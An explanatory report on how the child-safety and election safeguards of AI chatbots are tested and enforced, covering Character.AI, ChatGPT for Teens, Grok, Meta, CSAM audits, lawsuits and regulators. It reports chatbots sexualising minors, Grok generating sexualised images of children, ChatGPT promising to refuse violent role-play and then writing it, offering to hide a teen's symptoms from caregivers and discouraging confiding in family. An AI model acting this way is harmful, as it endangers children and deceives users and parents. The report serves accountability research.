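Two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, ran the largest published test of Character.AI. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 of its characters, and ParentsTogether Action (2025) reports 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The researchers used accounts for fictional children aged 13 to 17, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*, and the harmful interactions included sexual, manipulative, violent and racist content.

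This is a rate per hour, so it isn't comparable with the share of ChatGPT's replies that were wrong. It may be the more useful measure for a companion chatbot, because parents care about how much of this a child sees in an evening. But the adults steered each conversation, and a child with other interests might see much less.

Character.AI said that users had created two of the characters, which imitated celebrities, and that it had removed them. Removing them has little effect when anyone can make another. In October 2025 the company went further and announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, so the study describes a product that children are no longer supposed to be able to use. How well the ban works depends on the age check, and *AI Companions Decoded*, from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had earlier found age limits on companion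 chatbots easy to get round.

### What a risk rating covers

Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, gives AI products an overall rating on a five-level scale from Minimal to Unacceptable risk. Where it can, it tests through teenage accounts with the product's protections switched on. The results for the main chatbots are mostly poor:

| Product | Overall rating |
|---|---|
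| Claude | Moderate |
| Gemini for under-13s, for teenagers and for schools | High |
| Meta AI | Unacceptable |
| Grok | Unacceptable |
| AI features in Google Search | Unacceptable |
| ChatGPT, including its version for teenagers | Unacceptable |

Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) criticises both of Google's consumer versions for minors as adult products with some safety features added. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025) credits Gemini with some strengths but finds its protections inconsistent and its mental health support lacking. Google replied that it had specific safeguards for users under 18 but admitted that some answers had not worked as intended, and it added further protections.

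Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists the ratings for Grok and Claude. After the Grok report came out in January 2026, Steve Padilla, a California state senator who wrote the state's chatbot law, accused xAI of breaking that law by giving children sexual content, according to TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*.

These ratings measure a product's risk to children, not how well the company keeps its promises. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, reviewers weigh how severe a harm is against how likely it is, and one severe harm that happens often enough decides the whole rating. They also consider how many children use a product and whether a family can turn the feature off. Users cannot turn off Google Search's AI features, which counted against the product. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google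 Search details concerns* reports that these features repeatedly missed signs that a child was in crisis.

Ratings also depend on the use being assessed. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) and rated mental health support an Unacceptable use for teenagers. Claude's better overall rating therefore doesn't mean that it is safe for teenagers to use for this purpose.

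Common Sense Media lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute, which now does the testing. Anthropic's product has the best rating in the table and OpenAI's has the worst, so the ratings give little reason to conclude that funders are rated more leniently.

### ChatGPT before and after its version for teenagers

The most detailed test so far is of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced on 18 August 2026. The Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, so it could repeat those prompts on the new version. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in all, mostly from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17.

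OpenAI kept some of its main promises. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) found that ChatGPT generally did not help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and that it refused openly romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch. Testers could still get it to answer as though it were their partner if the conversation was less direct.

ChatGPT did worse at referring teenagers to someone who could help. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The Institute tested those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and counted how often ChatGPT's replies included each kind of help.

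| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute set a pass mark of 95 percent and correctly concluded that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. But ChatGPT had missed 23 percent before the launch, and a change of three percentage points is only about six replies out of 201, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, at about 20 replies, is less likely to be chance, and results varied widely by topic. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63 percent to 3 percent on depression but rose from 4 percent to 58 percent on drugs and alcohol. Changes that large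 suggest that OpenAI changed the model or its instructions.

The Institute's standard also differs from OpenAI's promise. OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would encourage teenagers to talk to someone they trust, and would give crisis contacts only if the danger was immediate. If ChatGPT told a depressed girl to speak to her mother and mentioned nobody else, the Institute would count that as a missed referral, but unless she was in immediate danger, OpenAI could say it had kept its promise. On the measure closest to that promise, encouragement to talk to a trusted adult, ChatGPT improved to 94 percent.

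The defence is weaker for suicide and self-harm prompts, where the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88 percent to 77 percent. Across all 201 prompts, ChatGPT was also less likely than before to use urgent language, such as telling the user to get help immediately.

OpenAI told Axios that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. The two findings can both be correct, because the increase might come from more teenagers using ChatGPT or from ChatGPT showing hotlines when nobody needs one. The Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for it. OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the share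 of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

The clearest evidence of a promise not kept concerns OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT should not imply to teenagers that it has feelings. Testers ran 168 prompts about growing up and relationships on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were much the same as before the launch. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour and described what it enjoyed doing with people. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester used ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

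These replies seem to break OpenAI's own rule, and judging them takes no medical training. ChatGPT does say that it has no feelings when someone asks directly, so the breach is in its tone, which may matter more to a lonely 13-year-old than the disclaimer.

Testers also found that ChatGPT clearly broke two of OpenAI's rules for minors. One forbids first-person violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic, but ChatGPT said it would not take part in such a scene and then wrote it. The other bars it from helping a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver, but ChatGPT agreed to delete a tester's account of psychotic symptoms from its memory, though it also suggested talking to an adult. These two cases don't show how often such failures happen to real users.

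The Institute acknowledges that if OpenAI changed the underlying model during those weeks, the new version for teenagers may not have caused the differences between the before and after results. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in the middle of the second round. The Institute also didn't calculate how often its graders agreed with each other.

### Whether parents hear about a crisis

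The Institute tested what triggers OpenAI's warnings to parents by creating more than a dozen new accounts and linking each to a parent's account. Testers then talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, but no warning arrived.

OpenAI objected that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. It added this information to its help pages after seeing a draft of the assessment. The Institute rechecked and found that only some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark, but it didn't publish how many. The more of those accounts that produced no alert, the stronger the evidence of a fault.

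Accounts that the Institute used for longer did produce alerts, though only four:

| Round | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| After launch | 251 | 2 | Both within the hour |

The Institute concludes that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI's linking delay would explain the pattern about as well, because the accounts in longer use had plenty of time to finish linking. One of the alerts after the launch dates from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account didn't have weeks of history unless testers had been using it earlier. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by linking the accounts, waiting a day, and then disclosing a crisis once.

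Even if OpenAI is right, parents could reasonably have been misled. A mother who linked the accounts because she feared for her son that evening would not have known that the alerts weren't working yet. The alerts that did arrive did not include the time of the conversation, which makes it harder for a parent to know what to do. By comparison, the Institute says that some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

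Other controls are looser than their names suggest. Parents can set Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers, but a teenager can leave that mode at any time. OpenAI confirmed to Axios that it designed the mode this way deliberately. Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, are stricter, but testers found a way around those too.

The teenager also has to agree to link their account to a parent's and can unlink it at any time. The Institute criticizes OpenAI for publishing no safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check its claims. The share of teenage accounts with a linked parent would be a useful first figure to publish, since it would show the maximum number of families the alerts can reach.

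### Whether software can tell a child from an adult

In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate could register for ChatGPT as 13-year-olds without proving their age or a parent's consent. OpenAI has since begun to estimate users' ages, partly to catch children who claim to be adults. The Institute tested this over seven days with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts full of signs that the user was in middle school. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but none of the accounts switched to the version for teenagers.

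ChatGPT's replies and the company's age system work separately, so a parent who sees ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old cannot tell from that whether the protections for teenagers are on.

OpenAI told Fried that the system deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, so a seven-day test may have ended too early. During that time, the user gets some extra protection, but less than in ChatGPT for Teens. Two weeks is a long time for a child in distress, but deciding faster would probably mean misjudging more adults.

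The number of accounts was also too small to show how often the system fails. If the Institute had used five accounts and none had switched, the system could still be catching as many as 45 percent of such children. At that rate, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.55<sup>5</sup>, or about 5 percent. Adults acting as children may also give different signals from real children, such as the times they log on. The result is therefore a poor measure of the system's overall error rate, though it is good evidence that children can stay on an adult account for at least a week.

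The opposite error, treating adults as minors, is even harder to measure from outside, because testers would need many real adults willing to share their account history. OpenAI could publish the number of adults who prove their age after the system misjudges them, much as Anthropic already publishes figures for appeals against its bans. That number would undercount the mistakes, since some adults won't bother to prove their age.

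### Benchmarks that test the model alone

Academic researchers mostly test models directly, without setting up accounts. Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) built *MinorBench*, a set of questions that children might ask and a chatbot should refuse. They tested six models under different system prompts and found large differences in how well the models protected children. *Safe-Child-LLM*, also from 2025, uses 200 harmful prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and grades refusals on a scale from 0 to 5.

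Neither benchmark covers age checks, parental alerts or the classifiers a company runs around its model, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's product for teenagers works. They are more useful for judging products that other organisations build by adding their own system prompts to a model such as Claude. *MinorBench* is especially useful for this because it varies the system prompt.

Both benchmarks reward refusal, so over-refusal, such as declining every question about puberty, could pass for caution.

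### The one training dataset that outsiders could inspect

US law keeps almost every outside group from directly testing whether an image generator will produce CSAM. Outsiders can sometimes examine a model's training data instead, as one researcher did in 2023.

LAION, a German nonprofit, published LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, checked the dataset for CSAM, mainly through hash matching. In December 2023 he reported 3,226 suspected cases. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them.

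That is fewer than one suspected image in a million, but each confirmed image records the abuse of a child. The true number was probably higher, because hash matching misses new material and many of the original links were already dead.

LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after using lists from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation, to remove 2,236 links. It could not remove the links from copies people had already downloaded, and the cleaning did not change models already trained on the old version.

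Thiel could do this because LAION had published the list of links. Large developers generally don't publish their training data, partly for commercial and legal reasons, so outsiders can't compare it with a list of known CSAM. Studying the finished model doesn't help much either. An abusive output would not prove that abusive images were in the training data, because a model can combine things it learned separately.

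The Safety by Design companies promised to clean their training data, but outsiders mostly cannot check whether they have. Thiel was able to find a problem in LAION's dataset because it was open, and LAION received bad publicity that a developer with a worse but private dataset would have avoided.

A company could also have its dataset checked while keeping it secret. An organisation that holds the hashes of known CSAM could run the comparison on the company's own computers and publish only the number of matches. The public would then have a figure that someone outside the company had checked.

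### What counts of abusive images can show

The Internet Watch Foundation examines abusive material that people have already put online. Its figures for 2025 come from three announcements it published in 2026: *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, and *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*. For two of the measures, the charity gave only the percentage change, so the 2024 figures are calculated from that change.

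| Realistic AI-generated CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained it | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |

A journalist could use these figures to write that the problem had grown by a seventh, more than doubled, or exploded. If the charity defined the material the same way each time, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,590. Offenders may not have made fewer, because analysts count only what they find, and one large collection on one forum can change a year's total. The growth in videos almost certainly reflects a real change, because it is so large and video generators improved enormously over the same period.

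These numbers don't measure whether a particular developer kept its promises, because analysts know where they found a file but often can't tell which model made it. An offender may have removed the provenance data, retrained a downloaded model, or used one tool to make a picture and another to animate it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) draws on offenders' dark web conversations, which may name tools, but offenders' statements are weak evidence against a company. Identifying the source is much easier when a chatbot posts its images publicly under its own name, as Grok did on X in early 2026.

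Where a file is found can be evidence about the platform that carried it. In 2025 the charity found AI-generated CSAM on AI companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media. A social network that promised to detect and remove such material is responsible for an advert it accepted, whichever model made the image.

The charity could probably attribute more files if developers such as Google and OpenAI let it use all their tools for recognising images made by their products. A match would be strong evidence that a company's product had made an abusive image, but the lack of a match would prove little, because editing might have removed the watermark.

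## Incidents, leaked documents and official investigations

A tester who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can't tell whether the company overlooked the problem, knew about it or wanted the product to behave that way. Internal documents sometimes show which it was. They become public when an employee leaks them, or when a court or regulator orders the company to hand them over.

Much of this evidence comes from legal proceedings, and its weight depends on the stage a case has reached. A complaint contains allegations that the plaintiff still has to prove. A settlement ends a case, usually without a ruling on the facts. A finding is a decision by a court, jury or regulator that a company broke the law. By early December 2026 there were many allegations about AI chatbots but very few findings.

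### Grok's images of real people

xAI never signed the Safety by Design principles, but it had rules of its own. Its acceptable use policy banned the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people. X, the social network that Grok is built into, said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation.

In December 2025, xAI gave all users Grok's tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People on X began asking Grok to undress the person in a photograph, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes being physically hurt.

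Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 CSAM images. That number is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. Roughly 100 of the sampled images were sexualised and appeared to show children, and the Center scaled that count up to the full set. Chance variation alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Not every such image necessarily meets the legal definition of CSAM, but Grok's rules forbade all of them, and even the low end of the range is a serious failure.

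xAI first limited the image tools on X to paying users. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Ofcom, the British media regulator, called this a "welcome development" but kept investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that its legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million.

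Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, on 23 November. Virginia argues that the company removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users. It cites Grok's published system prompt, which contained an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police.

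The system prompt is good evidence because xAI wrote and published it. It shows that somebody at the company had thought about the word "teenage" and chosen a permissive reading. Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Having such a small team makes it harder for xAI to argue that it took reasonable care, though it doesn't prove that anyone intended the result. As Rankin notes, the two states' complaints rely heavily on news reports. If the cases go ahead, the states can demand internal emails and test results, which could show much more.

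### What British and European regulators have decided about Grok

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information from X and announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts Ofcom controlled. It can therefore compare a company's records with its own tests, which neither the Brennan Center nor Common Sense Media could do.

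On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), staff had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, and X fixed this at once. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case. Ofcom has not published even a provisional decision on the Grok images. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

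The law also limits which companies Ofcom can pursue. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that in February Ofcom decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. Anything a chatbot makes and a user shares on a social network counts as user content under the Act. But Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search several websites, and it can't generate pornography.

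The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised". This is the Commission's reason for opening the case, not a finding. The case was still undecided on 3 December.

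X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The Act makes these reports compulsory, but X could apparently leave out its riskiest feature by deciding that it was a separate service. Vergnolle wants the Commission to prohibit this.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The fine did not concern Grok's images.

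### Meta's rules for conversations with children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which contained rules for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell a child that their body was attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

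Sixteen months earlier, Meta had adopted the Safety by Design principles, which also cover text. Some examples in Meta's rules may not have met the white paper's definition of exploitation material, but the rules are very hard to reconcile with the aim of the pledge.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It later restricted its chatbots from talking to teenagers about self-harm or inappropriate relationships. eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure* describes this change and others made by several companies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies that month warning them about harm to children.

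An outside test could not have produced this evidence. A researcher who got a flirtatious reply on a child's account would probably have reported a failed safeguard, and Meta could have called it a rare mistake. The document showed that such a reply could have been within Meta's rules. It didn't show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children, because a model may depart from permissive rules as easily as from strict ones, and Reuters reported that the standards did not necessarily describe the answers Meta preferred.

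### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to one of the company's chatbot characters. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

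In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, before a jury heard Garcia's case. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. The settlements did not establish whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths, and they ended the families' chance to make internal documents public at trial. Character.AI had announced its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s three months before the settlement, so the lawsuits may have changed the product without any ruling.

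The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in April 2025. OpenAI had said it trained its models to steer people who mentioned suicide towards help. In a complaint filed in August 2025, his parents alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued.

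If the parents prove the last allegation, it will matter a great deal, because it would mean that the classifier caught the crisis and nobody acted. The weakness would then be in what the company chose to do with the warning, rather than in the technology. Only the company's records can show whether that happened or the classifier missed the crisis.

OpenAI denied responsibility, replying in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since ChatGPT has also urged researchers posing as teenagers to get help and then given them harmful advice. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month.

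In June 2026, MLex (2026) counted at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Many of these cases are now before a court in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families there are learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

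### Grok and the 2024 ballot

The clearest election case involved a text answer from Grok. After President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, the chatbot told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states, implying that Kamala Harris could not replace him there. The deadline had not passed in any of the nine. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but people shared the answer on social media, where it reached millions.

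On 5 August, the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote an open letter to Elon Musk, who owned both X and xAI. They complained that Grok had repeated the error for more than a week before the company corrected it. They also asked X to send voters to CanIVote.org, a website run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, as ChatGPT already did. Later that month Grok began to show a link to Vote.gov, the federal government's site, before answering questions about the election.

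X had signed the Munich accord in February, but Grok's error didn't breach it because the accord didn't cover text or honest mistakes. The officials got the change they wanted through publicity and a specific request that was easy to meet. The link doesn't correct the answer below it, but careful voters can use it to check that answer.

### American inquiries in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). FTC commissioner Mark Meador cited the Reuters report on Meta in a statement supporting the inquiry.

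The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required the companies to explain within 45 days how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce their age limits, and what they tell parents. Answering the Brennan Center's questionnaire on the Munich accord, by contrast, was voluntary.

The orders are part of a study, however, and do not accuse any company of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex in June 2026 that such studies usually take about five years but that he expected this report "sometime next year". He wanted to understand the market before suing anyone.

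In October 2026 the FTC began an investigation that could lead to lawsuits. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The subpoenas, sent after unreleased models hacked websites, focus on security incidents and safeguards. They also ask for marketing materials, so the FTC can compare what the companies told customers with the companies' own documents.

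Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October, and another 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The 42 may include states that have sued. The October complaints allege that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and gives dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing.

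The eight lawsuits are better read as one set of allegations filed in eight courts than as eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

The main proceedings had reached very different stages by early December 2026:

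| Proceeding | Stage | Decided so far |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia and Oregon against X, SpaceX and xAI | Complaints filed in November 2026 | Nothing |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Complaints filed in October 2026 | Nothing |
| Raine family against OpenAI | Before the court | Nothing on responsibility for the death |
| Garcia and other families against Character.AI | Settled | No ruling on responsibility for the deaths |
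| Ofcom on X and Grok | Open since January 2026 | No findings |
| European Commission on X and Grok | Open since January 2026 | No decision |
| New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict and judge's order | Meta broke state consumer law; $942 million |

The New Mexico case is the only one in the table with a finding against a company, and it concerned Meta's social networks, not its chatbots. Mills also reports a finding against a smaller chatbot company, the maker of the companion app Replika. Italy fined it €5 million for privacy violations, partly because of the app's poor age checks.

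### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Meta told parents that its platforms were safe for children. No law required it to say this, but once it had, New Mexico could sue it for making a false statement. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act, and in August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. Newsroom America describes the case as the template for the eight states' suits against OpenAI.

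Under federal law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. State laws are broadly similar, though details such as penalties differ. Virginia, for example, is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. These laws punish false statements, but they don't require a company to make any promises.

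Suppose a company writes that it scans every uploaded image for known CSAM, but its records show that it switched the scanner off for three months. The statement was false, and a parent might well have relied on it. If the company had written that it "may employ" scanning, a state would have little basis for a case. Firm promises are therefore more useful to the public but riskier for the company, so a cautious lawyer will prefer wording like that of the Munich accord.

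Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. A judge could decide that, with the new protections, OpenAI doesn't need to change the product further, but the protections don't affect whether its earlier statements about safety were true when it made them.

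Virginia's case against xAI relies partly on the same principle. The state alleges that X's January announcement about blocking edits to images of real people was misleading because the standalone Grok app and website still allowed them. Any company that announces a fix for one product and lets readers assume it covers others risks a similar allegation.

Ferguson told MLex that the FTC would apply existing deception law to chatbots instead of inventing new theories. The agency has already done this with other AI products, settling with Workado over claims about how well the company's software detected AI-written text and finalising an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Neither case involved children or elections, but the FTC could challenge a published safety score or a claim about parental alerts in the same way.

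### Statutes that turn promises into duties

Legislatures can also turn companies' voluntary commitments into legal requirements. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have and publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

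These duties overlap with OpenAI's promises to teenagers, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator. Some of the duties apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, so a company may avoid them if it never tries to work out users' ages. OpenAI estimates ages and so takes on more of these duties.

In the European Union, a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added the ban, which also covers AI-generated CSAM, by amending the AI Act. Companies in the Safety by Design initiative had promised in 2024 to remove such tools from their platforms and search results. The ban also applies to companies that made no such promise. The Act's fines for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

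The ban may be hard to enforce against the worst offenders. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. The researchers found manipulated images still online for only eight. For another 22, they found pages that put a politician's name and biography or portrait next to links to nudification tools. Much of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU. The researchers want the ban to cover those gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

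Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule, given that the Commission hasn't finished enforcing the one it had when Grok's images appeared. But the ban is simpler to apply. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to show that X assessed or managed a risk badly, which can take years of argument. Under the ban, regulators have to decide whether a tool is of the prohibited type, though they may still disagree about whether that includes a general chatbot with weak safeguards.

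### Why American courts rejected election-deepfake laws

American states have had much less success turning companies' election commitments into law. In 2024, California banned people from maliciously distributing deceptive AI-made or altered content about candidates and elections in the months around a vote. A second law required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws.

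Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The law restricted speech because of its content, so under the First Amendment California had to show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that fair elections are a compelling reason, but the law also covered satire and political exaggeration, and it let almost anyone who received a video sue over it. It allowed parody only with a label, and the required lettering would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In his view, the state could rely on narrower tools, such as existing defamation law, and on people's freedom to answer falsehoods.

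Mendez rejected the second law under Section 230, a federal statute that generally prevents states from holding platforms responsible for what their users post, so he didn't need to decide whether the law violated free speech. In January 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii struck down the state's deepfake law on free-speech grounds, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

X joined the challenge to California's platform law and sued Minnesota over a similar one, although it had signed the Munich accord. These positions are consistent because the First Amendment restrains governments, so a company may choose to remove a fake that a state cannot order it to remove. Voluntary promises therefore matter more for elections than for child abuse, since the Constitution does not protect images of real children's abuse and legislatures can ban them.

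The rulings leave room for narrower laws. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to cloned voices giving the wrong polling date would stand a much better chance in court than California's did. Laws that apply regardless of what a picture shows, such as California's AI Transparency Act, also avoid singling out political speech. A state could presumably sue a company that lied to customers about its election safeguards, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims.

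### Why cases don't give a failure rate

A death or a leaked rule can prove that a safeguard failed, or that a company never intended to have one, but it can't show how often this happens. Lawsuits are a particularly poor sample because a family has to find the conversations, connect them to the harm, and get a lawyer to take the case. Many serious failures will never lead to a lawsuit. Lawyers also choose the most shocking conversations, which may be quite unlike ordinary ones.

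OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, including adults. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in a thousand of them, 1,200 people would get a bad response each week, and at one in ten, 120,000 would. Either rate could lead to a few dozen lawsuits, so the number of lawsuits doesn't show how often ChatGPT responds badly.

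Outsiders could count the images Grok posted publicly, but they can't sample private conversations. The FTC's orders require companies to explain how they measure and monitor harm to young users. If the companies have been measuring rates of harm, the FTC's 2027 report could include figures that no lawsuit has produced.
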